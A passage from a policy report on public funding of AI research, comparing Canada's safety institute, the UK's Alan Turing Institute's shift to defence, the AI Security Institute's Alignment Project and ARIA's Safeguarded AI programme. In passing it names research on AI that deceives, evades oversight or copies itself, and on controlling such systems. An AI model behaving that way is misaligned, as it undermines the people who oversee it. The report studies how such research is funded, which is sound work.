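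Both percentages also leave out safety spending outside the institute. The biggest item is the C$300 million that Canada and Germany committed to LawZero in September 2026. The split is unknown, but if Canada paid half, its safety commitments for the year would come to C$200 million, or about 8% of the enlarged total. Almost any plausible Canadian share would exceed what the institute received in June. So 2% is a fair figure for the institute but understates Canada's overall spending on safety.

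The C$130 million for commercialisation is 2.6 times the safety institute's new money. It goes to programmes at the national institutes, Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute, including support for founders who build companies from research. ISED writes that the institutes "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies", but it sets them no similar requirement for safety. A researcher at Mila with a method for catching deceptive models could apply for a one-year safety grant or join a start-up programme, and Mila now has more money and clearer instructions for the start-up programme.

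A start-up that sells safety tools could satisfy both aims, but it would tend to work on problems that customers pay to solve. Public money for AI safety is most useful for problems that customers don't pay to solve.

### Ministers, critics and the limits of money

In the strategy, ISED treats safety mainly as a way to get Canadians to use AI. The government wants 60% of businesses to adopt AI by 2034, up from 12%, and sees public distrust as an obstacle. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to a survey ISED cites. ISED calls trust "the north star of this strategy" and plans a certification scheme to help people identify trustworthy products.

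This gives ministers a reason to fund safety even when their main interest is growth. But people can come to trust a product that isn't safe, and a reassuring label might raise adoption faster than years of alignment research. If the government measures success by trust, officials will have little reason to fund research that mostly uncovers safety problems.

AI minister Evan Solomon presents the strategy as a balance between large opportunities and real concerns. He has said that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation, according to Geist in *AI for All, Details to Follow*. That government's proposed AI law died in Parliament in early 2025, and the new strategy includes no replacement. Solomon plans to rely on privacy and online safety laws instead.

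Shingai Manjengwa, who leads AI education at Mila, thinks the institute's 2% share of public AI money should concern Canadians. She argues that safety is a public good that only the government may be willing to fund, and notes that Britain launched its safety institute with £100 million, more than three times Canada's new commitment. She discloses that the strategy funds Mila, which would probably benefit from more safety money. Her argument about incentives is still sound, but it supports safety spending in general more than it supports this institute. CIFAR had committed only a small part of its first C$27 million, so a much larger budget would need more good applicants, bigger grants or both.

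Michael Geist, a Canadian technology law scholar, argues that more money for the safety institute can't by itself solve problems such as automated hiring decisions or police use of AI. The institute's lack of powers supports his argument, because even if its researchers proved that a hiring tool discriminates, the company could keep selling it unless some other law applied. Geist accepts the decision not to copy the European Union's AI Act, but he wants legal requirements for transparency, including disclosure of where organisations use AI and what companies trained their models on. Helen Hayes of McGill University made a related complaint that she found little for children beyond literacy programmes and a promise of legislation (Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*).

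Since June the government has put somewhat more weight on advanced AI. In October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed the partnership between their safety institutes with a stronger focus on frontier risks, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The November budget still centred on computing. It proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic capacity and money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026).

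## The Alan Turing Institute and the British government's turn to defence

Canadian ministers have steered their national institutes fairly gently, by earmarking money for commercialisation and giving small grants for safety. In July 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute and told it to put defence and national security first. By October 2026 the institute had a chief executive with a background in intelligence, who said its main focus would be "national resilience". This is the clearest case of a government changing a national AI institute's direction, but the aim wasn't to steer it toward safety.

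### A broad remit and one main payer

David Cameron's government set up the institute in 2015 to work on data science, and it added AI two years later, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Its members are five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that pays its core costs. Legally it is a charity for education in "data sciences", a broad purpose, and its researchers have worked on weather forecasting, air traffic control, digital copies of patients' hearts and romance scams. In its strategy, known as Turing 2.0, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) promised to take on some of society's "thorniest challenges" and chose health, the environment, and defence and national security. Defence was therefore one of its priorities more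 than two years before Kyle's letter.

In May 2024 EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million over five years, starting at £18 million and rising by £1 million a year. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records income of £49.0 million in the year to March 2025, of which EPSRC's core grant supplied £17.8 million, or 36%. The Vector Institute received a similar share of its income, 38%, from the federal government that year, but it also has provincial government support. The Alan Turing Institute's next largest source was £14.4 million earned through a subsidiary that works with the defence and security agencies. The core grant, other research council grants and the subsidiary's earnings together made up about three-quarters of the institute's income.

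The core grant also pays for things that project funders rarely cover, such as rent, lawyers and managers. The trustees aim to hold at least £9.2 million in reserve, which they equate to six months of operating costs. Operating costs for a full year would therefore be about £18.4 million, almost exactly the size of the core grant. With £11.1 million in free reserves, the institute could have covered those costs for about seven months without the grant.

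### Most of the cuts came first

The institute had started to shrink before Kyle became involved, because of an earlier review described in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Between May and December 2023, a panel chaired by the computer scientist Nick Jennings read the institute's documents and interviewed its staff, partners and outsiders from universities, business and government. Auditors separately checked its governance and spending.

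The panel thought the research was good but was less sure that the country needed a national institute to do it. Some researchers told the panel that a single university could have run the same programmes, and that they saw the institute as a competitor. Others disagreed. The panel did not settle the matter, but it concluded that not all the programmes added to what universities already did. It also found that the founding universities had too much say, and that nobody could give enough assurance about how the institute spent all its public money. It recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding, on condition that the institute had new governance, a clearer strategy, a business plan and a five-year financial plan.

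In 2024–25 the institute reviewed more than 100 projects to meet these conditions, and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them. In April 2025 its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that 22 of 104 projects would continue, according to the BBC. That would leave 82 that would not, four more than the first count. The institute also made cuts to save money, because it had run deficits of £8.8 million and £9.2 million in two successive years and was drawing on its reserves.

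The funder's conditions explain most of the narrowing of the institute's work, and Kyle's letter mainly affected which of the remaining subjects took priority. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* presents the loss of the 78 projects as a result of the minister's letter, but Girolami gave his figure about three months before Kyle wrote.

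Jean Innes, then chief executive, gave the total of 78 in the annual report without naming the projects, and said the decisions did not reflect the quality of the work. As she worded it, the total includes any projects that finished on schedule or moved to a university with their staff and continued there. If many projects moved, the institute's agenda changed much more than the country's did.

### The letter and the reply

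Kyle's timing had more to do with defence policy than with developments in AI research. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just committed Britain to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government review had called for the armed forces to use AI more.

Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent but said its "current reliance on public funding" obliged it to deliver value for money (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He wanted executives with a relevant background, and said the government could review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. He offered to maintain the government's defence and security research funding for three years, place more government defence staff inside the institute and supply "refreshed high-quality research problems". Work outside defence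 would have to be "reoriented" to support the new focus.

The offer of research problems goes further than anything in the Canadian strategy, where chair holders choose their own questions. The British government proposed to set some of the questions itself and to have its own people on site while researchers worked on them.

Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding if the institute did not do more defence research, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The substance is hardly in dispute, because Kyle had written in his letter that further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision", though this could be read as either a threat or an ordinary condition of public money. Staff also complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, about a "toxic internal culture". UnHerd (2025),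 in an opinion piece hostile to the institute, attributed the complaints to people whose projects had been cut. Some staff surely did complain for that reason, but 93 employees had already signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024, so the discontent was older than the turn to defence.

On 15 August, about six weeks after the letter, the institute agreed to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities (AI that Britain controls itself). Innes resigned twelve days later, and Kyle lost his post in a September reshuffle. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that staff were by then calling for a total change of leadership. Kyle had also wanted that change, but for quite different reasons.

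The policy continued after the minister left the post. That same month, a member of the House of Lords asked how the institute was performing against the terms of its £100 million award, including its performance indicators. Lord Vallance, answering for the government, gave no indicators but said that it was working to deliver Kyle's vision (*Alan Turing Institute*, reprinted by Parallel Parliament). In the autumn, the government was also asked how it would protect the institute's other research. The reply, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, began by restating the July letter.

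The institute's trustees commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise them on serving the government's defence ambitions. In October 2025 they launched a new programme, which still covered health and the environment as well as defence, according to Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Its main addition was a mission to protect power grids, water stations and transport networks from cyberattacks. One tool in development imitates an industrial control system closely enough that malicious software reveals what it was built to do.

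### A second review with a different yardstick

EPSRC's £100 million award always included a review at the halfway point. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency to which EPSRC belongs, published the result in April 2026. In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the agency credited the institute with scientific excellence but reported that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended:

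- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and priority-setting
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with important partners, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC

UKRI describes the review as independent. In its announcement, it doesn't explain how the panel gathered evidence or weighed the institute's benefits against its costs, so the panel's verdict on value for money is hard to assess. The last recommendation suggests that the institute and its funder had not yet agreed how to measure value for money.

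The verdict on alignment is easier to interpret. In 2023 Jennings's panel judged the three-part strategy appropriate for the next five years. Less than three years later, another panel working for the same funders wanted a single mission, close to the one Kyle had asked for. The institute had cut most of its projects in the meantime, so it was more focused than before, but the government now wanted it to focus on something different. An independent panel can judge fairly whether an institute serves national priorities, but the government sets those priorities, and it changed them partway through this grant.

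The panel could still be right. It is sensible to want external scientific advice back, particularly if officials are going to supply research problems. The panel may also have reached its view about defence on the merits.

### The new chief and the September plan

George Williamson took over in 2026. He had run the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies, a background that closely matches Kyle's request. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which Williamson said the institute would concentrate on national resilience, including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. He also wanted Britain to have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission. He said the institute can't match the big AI companies' budgets but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

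UKRI had asked for a reform plan by September 2026, which an independent assessor would then review. The plan doesn't seem to be public, but Williamson's interview in October gives a fair idea of its direction. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that an academic review had found "positive progress" on value for money and concluded that the institute was on the right trajectory. This may be the promised assessment, although the article calls it a midterm review. Either way, "progress" is a weaker word than "satisfactory", the standard the institute missed in April.

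The Alan Turing Institute's research has shifted toward defence more slowly than its leadership has. A job advertisement from late October 2026, in the institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, still lists environment and sustainability among its mission areas, alongside defence and fundamental AI research. Health is no longer listed. The institute may have given up health research, or someone may only have shortened a standard paragraph.

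### Ethics, standards and safety

In 2024, UKRI wrote in *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that the £100 million would support the three challenges and a programme for a "fair digital society". By December 2025, after an external review of its digital society and policy work that year, the institute was describing this work as a "developing" function that would respond to demand. The change matters because a demand-led team depends on someone asking for its research, and departments seldom commission criticism of their own systems. Researchers with their own programme can study a harm that no department has asked about.

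The institute also had a reserve for its safe and ethical AI programme, which fell from £0.8 million to £0.6 million over 2024–25. This doesn't show a cut, because a reserve shrinks whenever money is spent from it. Both figures are small for an organisation that spent £58.1 million in the year. The 2023 panel cited the UK AI Standards Hub, which the institute hosted, as evidence that the institute was playing a national role. The institute doesn't mention the hub in its account of its new programme. The hub may have survived under the policy function, but ministers and reviewers have shown little interest in it since.

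Some of the defence work is safety work under a broad definition. The institute is a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, industry and universities on security threats related to AI. Its researchers are also building tests for AI agents that would help defend infrastructure. In April 2026 the institute's public lecture series covered how institutions can withstand the effects of frontier AI (C2D3, *The Turing Lectures*, 2026). All of this could reduce harm from people who use AI to attack others, but it has much less to do with alignment.

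Williamson seems unlikely to fill that gap. He doubts claims that AI could wipe out humanity, and said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote. He could still fund research on controlling AI agents despite those doubts, but he has said he will emphasise other work. Ministers may not mind, because the government has already given the study of dangerous frontier models to a separate body, now called the AI Security Institute.

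### Did the institute miss language models?

The institute had few defenders when Kyle sent his letter. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, accused it of falling behind the frontier of AI research, spreading its work across health, the environment and ethics, and ignoring defence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). The last charge seems inconsistent with the accounts, which show the defence and security partnership as the second largest source of income. UnHerd reported a more damaging complaint from researchers and former staff, that the institute had failed to prepare the government for major technological developments. The most obvious of these was the rise of large language models.

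I find this charge convincing if it means that the institute failed to notice where the field was going, but not if it means that the institute should have built a rival to ChatGPT. It could not have built one on a core grant of about £15 million a year, most of which went on running costs. Noticing where the field was going would have taken far less money. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the institute published a strategy organised around three areas of application, and none of its headline challenges concerned what such models might do or how anyone could control them.

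The panel that spent most of 2023 reviewing the institute for the government didn't list falling behind on language models, the most important development in the field, as a main concern either. Its five main concerns were governance, carrying out the strategy, relations with others, financial management and operations.

It has been catching up since, at a modest scale. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project to find out how small a model could be and still reason well about a specialised task. The team produced a model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and trained it to answer health queries. The Alan Turing Institute reports that it performed about as well on that task as the best large models of the time. Small models are useful where data can't leave a hospital or a ministry. In October 2026 the institute advertised for a senior scientist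 to work on "sovereign language modelling", at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000 (the Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). Leading AI companies pay people with those skills far more, so whoever takes the job will probably do so for reasons other than pay.

### One mission or independent advice

The case for a single mission is stronger than some of the institute's critics suggested. Kyle wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Defence fits that description unusually well because much of the data is secret and hard for a university department to get. An institute with cleared staff and existing links to the intelligence agencies can do work that would not otherwise happen, whereas many universities can run a project on health data. By Kyle's standard, a turn to defence may well improve on 104 assorted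 projects.

Some supporters had their own interests. Louis Mosley, who told the BBC that Britain was in an AI arms race and that Kyle was right, heads the British arm of Palantir, which supplies software to Britain's armed forces.

Researchers stood to lose an adviser that could disagree with the government. The 2023 panel had ranked independence among the most important things a national institute needs, and wanted the institute to answer to no corporate or "other vested interests". It also warned of a tension between that independent role and taking money from large stakeholders. Suppose a team at the institute finds that a system for identifying targets fails badly in fog. If the defence ministry chose the question, supplied the data and has staff working nearby, the team may be able to tell the ministry quickly, which is valuable, but it will find it much harder to tell anyone else.

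The same panel had asked for a board on which no single member held a veto, mainly to reduce the founding universities' control. The institute rewrote its constitution in February 2024, and the board now has as many independent trustees as member-nominated ones, with an independent chair who holds the casting vote. The change was meant to protect the institute's impartiality. It may also have removed the people best placed to resist a minister, though there is no sign that the university trustees tried to.

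### What the core grant could and could not buy

Kyle had no legal power to set the institute's research agenda. His leverage came from a grant that covered nearly all of its running costs, a review that was coming anyway, and a defence budget that paid for much of the rest. The trustees accepted his priorities within six weeks. Redirecting the institute looks very cheap compared with the roughly fourfold premium that Myers found American scientists needed to make a modest change of topic.

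But the two prices are for different things. Kyle changed an organisation's purpose without requiring any heart specialist to become an expert in cyberattacks. The institute changed subject by ending projects, hiring for new ones and letting people go, and its annual report already included money for redundancies. This is faster than persuading researchers to retrain, but it also means that some of the old work continued elsewhere and that some of the new staff were probably doing similar work already. Nobody has published a count of who left, where they went or what they study now, so we can't tell how much defence research the country gained.

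Even with this much leverage, UKRI was still dissatisfied with the institute's alignment nine months after the letter. A minister who wanted results before the next election would have to start early.

A government could use the same method to steer an institute toward safety. It could make core funding depend on alignment research, ask for a chief executive who has done such research, and give the institute problems from the people who test frontier models. The trustees of an institute with seven months of reserves would probably agree to this too, but they would face the same pressure to agree when the next minister asked for something else.

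## Direct public funding of alignment research in Britain

While British ministers were turning the Alan Turing Institute toward defence, they were funding two newer bodies to work on AI safety. The AI Security Institute does research inside government and funds outside researchers, mainly through the £27 million Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The institute and the programme focus mostly on risks from advanced systems. Safety was their purpose from the start, so neither had to displace an older agenda, but both have changed since 2025.

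### A research team inside a ministry

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. The government started the institute with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard and that some tests need secret knowledge only the state has.

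The AI Security Institute now reports a budget of £66 million a year. That is about 12 times what Canada first set aside for its safety institute, and roughly three and a half times the Turing Institute's core grant. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million over an unspecified period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined. These financial sacrifices are better evidence on the talent test than anything Canada has published about its chairs.

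It is less clear how much safety research the hiring added. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. If a recruit would otherwise have studied safety at a company, the government has moved the work without increasing it. Hiring Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, is more likely to have added research. He joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, though that job might also have been in safety.

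### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Critics saw this as a change of purpose. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI.

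Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the Turing Institute five months later to put defence first. In his letter about the new name, however, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The renamed institute's research agenda of May 2025 still had alignment and control as one of its three main areas, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. The government launched the Alignment Project in July.

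Alignment research continued after the institute changed its name, and received more money in the following months. The institute now lists seven example research areas, including alignment, control, and AI that might copy itself or evade oversight. Bias isn't among them, whereas the Canadian programme gave one of its two largest grants to a project on bias.

The emphasis on security is clearer in the 2026 budget. The Treasury said the institute's £120 million was for testing and research on AI's capabilities and risks, and for technical standards. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes. None of this money is earmarked for alignment, though all of it is safety spending under a broad definition.

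### Putting the problem in other people's terms

The call for proposals in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* set two priority questions. The first was how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them. The second was how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Researchers usually call the first problem control and the second alignment.

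The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists research areas below those questions. The institute's staff wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. A group of outside advisers guides the fund's focus, and two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, particularly favour mathematical guarantees in statements published by the institute. Researchers can often pursue such guarantees without access to a frontier model, which suits a fund aimed at universities.

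The call invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. It made it easier for them to enter the field by drawing on disciplines they already knew, from learning theory to the cognitive sciences. In Myers's terms, this makes the call more similar to scientists' past work, so less funding should be enough to attract them.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. Their project applies the same tools to AI. They have to learn about AI, but most of their mathematics still applies. In one part of the project, they study how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. In another, they study what developers could achieve by making a system forget things, which employers can't do with employees.

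Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach with today's optimisers. They are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that merely look good. Also at Stanford, John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, and Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, according to Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

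### From 800 proposals to 60 projects

The selection went through four steps, which the institute describes in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and in the call:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025, six weeks after the launch. More than 800 arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its timetable allowed one week for this.
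3. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to work with a "research sponsor" from the institute on its plan, its budget and its account of how the research would make AI safer.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60. The institute had planned to notify applicants in November, and the government announced the results in February 2026.

At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, but nearly 60% of those shortlisted did, so most rejections came before the shortlist. A week is a short time to sort 800 proposals, particularly if good ideas from unfamiliar fields take longer to recognise.

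If a physicist's proposal misunderstands the safety problem, a reviewer can only accept or reject it, but the research sponsor can explain the problem and help the physicist rewrite the proposal. The institute's alignment team also offers winners advice during the project. Professors who have never worked on alignment may need this help as much as the money, and a funder can offer it only if it employs people who do alignment research.

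Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, or around US$600,000. That is far more than CIFAR's C$100,000 Catalyst Grants, but less than Myers's extra US$1 million a year, so the fund probably attracted mainly people whose methods already suited the call.

The projects are also short. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects the institute funded directly and six to 24 months for the others. Six months is too short to train a doctoral student. One applicant complained that work had to start within two weeks of the decision, which left no time to recruit.

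Winners could also get free cloud credits from Amazon Web Services for experiments on control and for stress tests of models, according to the UK government. The credits matter less to an economist than to Silverstein and Ganguli, who need to train fairly large models to find out whether their optimiser works.

When the institute announced the 60 projects, it said applications for another round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The change could undo some of the redirection. Mancuso and Broström cited evidence that winners of targeted grants drift away from the topic after a few years, and they will probably drift sooner if the grant ends after one year and they have nothing similar to apply for.

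### Who paid, and what Canada got

The fund had about £15 million at its launch and £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, about a fifth of the new total. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder), ARIA and the Canadian and Australian governments. The published totals don't separate British public money from the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much of this publicly organised programme is privately funded.

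Canada's safety institute contributed C$1 million through CIFAR (Government of Canada, 2025), about 2% of the final fund. The four Canadian grants of C$165,000 each can be extended for a second year, but the first year uses C$660,000, and the remaining C$340,000 would extend only two of them unless CIFAR adds money.

The statisticians Bei Jiang and Linglong Kong at Amii lead the projects on rare failures and corrective training. Jiang's is a good example of a short move into alignment research from another field. Other fields have long had tools for estimating the odds of very rare events, and Amii (2026) notes that AI researchers underuse them. Zhijing Jin at the Vector Institute is applying game theory to groups of AI agents that work together without supervision. In the fourth project, Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto is studying how AI learns and generalises, using simulated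 particle physics data for which researchers know exactly what a model should learn.

Brooks describes Kahn's project without saying how it would make AI safer. The project could well help, since people who understand training better should find it easier to control. But a physicist interested in machine learning might have proposed the same project to an ordinary science funder. Jin, Kong and Jiang also hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so CIFAR was already paying three of the four leaders.

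### How many were new to alignment

A count of recipients who had never worked on alignment before would be the best available sign that the money changed what people study, but nobody seems to have published one. The institute reports that the projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but a recipient's field doesn't show whether they were already interested in safety.

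Besides the eight projects already mentioned, the institute has highlighted one on Scientist AI by LawZero, which was clearly not new to the subject. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the fund's outside advisers. He may have had no part in the decision, since reviewers and a moderation board chose the projects, but a fund meant to attract newcomers should be careful about appearing to favor insiders.

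Ganguli wasn't entirely new to alignment either. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had listed him among the recipients of an earlier US$15.7 million alignment programme, for research on interpreting what happens inside models. The other seven projects are led by people in economics, statistics, physics, engineering and computer science. Some of them were probably new to alignment, but their fields don't settle that, since a statistician can have thought about it for years. Publicists also tend to pick striking examples, so these nine are weak evidence about the other projects.

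A researcher could produce the missing count in a few weeks by taking the institute's published list of awardees, reading what each leader wrote before July 2025, and sorting the leaders into newcomers, people from neighbouring topics and established alignment researchers. Studying the 41 shortlisted teams that did not win funding would be even more useful. They had the same four weeks of coaching as the winners, so comparing the two groups' later papers would help to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the advice.

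### ARIA's plan for mathematical guarantees

ARIA gives one programme director a technical goal to pursue and the freedom to change the plan. ARIA defines a programme partly by this goal, which should be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, published his goal in early 2024. He wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in places where failure is dangerous, with mathematical guarantees of safety. For a power grid, the method would go roughly like this:

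1. Engineers and AI systems build a mathematical model of the grid.
2. People write a specification, for example an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI produces a control system, together with a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the control system meets the specification.
4. A small, well-understood program checks the certificate.

Finding a certificate can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. They do have to trust the specification and the model of the grid, because even a flawless proof wouldn't protect anyone if the model were wrong. Dalrymple hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such "gatekeepers".

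The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing and checking the mathematics, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications. For the second part, ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant. It had asked applicants to create a non-profit with strict governance and security, and it paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals. The final deadline was 1 October 2025.

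ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would "come online soon by default", and thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they shouldn't stop right away, and the chief executive agreed.

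ARIA concluded that companies would produce the result anyway, so it kept the £18 million for something they might not do. Few public funders ever apply additionality reasoning this way, and a ministry with a signed contribution agreement and a logic model would have found it much harder. But several teams had already prepared detailed proposals for the cancelled competition. The non-profit's governance rules were also lost, so if these abilities arrive "by default", they will arrive inside companies without those rules.

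Nora Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, after taking over as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser. The £18 million went to the tools, which large numbers of AI agents could use to produce software with proofs attached. ARIA intends to make them open source. Ammann also gave up on an early international agreement about gatekeepers, which she considered less likely than before, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An American defence programme had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter, but writing the proofs took too much human effort for large systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between places such as power stations.

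The programme has therefore moved from changing how the world deploys powerful AI toward protecting critical systems from attack. The Turing Institute made a similar move for different reasons. The programme could still help people oversee AI, because a proof lets them check work they can't follow line by line. Ammann acknowledges that the plan depends on how aligned the AI agents are, and she is still trying to answer, among other questions, whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The Alignment Project funds research on that question.

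Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train new models on the open tools, since a proof checker is harder to fool than ordinary software tests. That would give ARIA's work a much wider reach, but it would also make frontier models more capable.

Safeguarded AI ends in 2027. Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as credible demonstrations on important systems, plus the tools that made them possible. An evaluator could check both, but would find it harder to check her larger hope that others will build the most important applications after the programme ends.

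### Inquiries without an audit

Nobody seems to have published an audit or a programme evaluation of the Alignment Project or Safeguarded AI. The Turing Institute went through two reviews in three years, though its core grant is much smaller than the AI Security Institute's budget. The newer bodies have had less time to produce results, but the AI Security Institute has spent public money since 2023.

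Parliament has looked at the institute mainly as part of Britain's defences against dangerous AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" and identified ten gaps in the rules around it, including the lack of any legal right to examine models. The MPs also wanted the government to protect the institute's access to talent. They were assessing Britain's safety rules, so their praise doesn't show whether £66 million a year is well spent or whether the grants changed anyone's research.

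According to a letter of complaint published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked the institute for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when members were away. The institute gave evidence in October, after former employees of AI companies and representatives of four developers had done so.

The questions about ARIA concern its independence. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain ARIA's chair while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford chairs the whole agency, and nothing suggests he influenced Safeguarded AI. But the programme's managers decide what to fund partly by guessing what AI companies will do next, so the public has reason to want a chair who doesn't work for one.

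### Public money or private money

Companies and donors were paying for alignment research before the British government was. Open Philanthropy gave US$15.7 million to professors at universities such as Stanford, Princeton and Toronto after an open call much like the Alignment Project's. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a fund linked to the forum awarded more than US$5 million to 11 recipients, though the topics were closer to misuse and model testing than to alignment. Companies also do a lot of the research themselves. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind teams working on subjects including oversight, interpretability and loss of control.

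The Alignment Project, at about US$36 million, is bigger than those two grant programmes combined, but some of its money is also private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to support independent research outside frontier labs, and it might otherwise have funded similar research through someone else. If so, the institute didn't add that money to the field, but it still helped by choosing the topics, attracting 800 applications and coaching the finalists.

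The timing also suggests that private money and alarm over new models drove most of the growth in alignment research up to 2025. The institute announced its grants in February 2026, so they can't explain that growth. Its own staff started work earlier, but many of them learned the subject at companies. The most likely public contribution is a wider range of disciplines, since the institute sought out economists, statisticians and physicists whom companies had less reason to hire.

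The institute's choice of underrated topics offers a way to test whether it can influence the wider field. If the number of papers on those topics grows faster after 2025 than the number on alignment topics the agenda left out, and researchers without grants from the fund contribute to that growth, the institute can reasonably claim to have influenced the field. If only grant holders publish more, the fund will have paid for more papers without drawing in other researchers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the institute's staff may have picked topics that were about to become popular anyway.

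More papers wouldn't show that alignment had become easier. In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister about AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

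## Research institute networks in France, Germany and the United States

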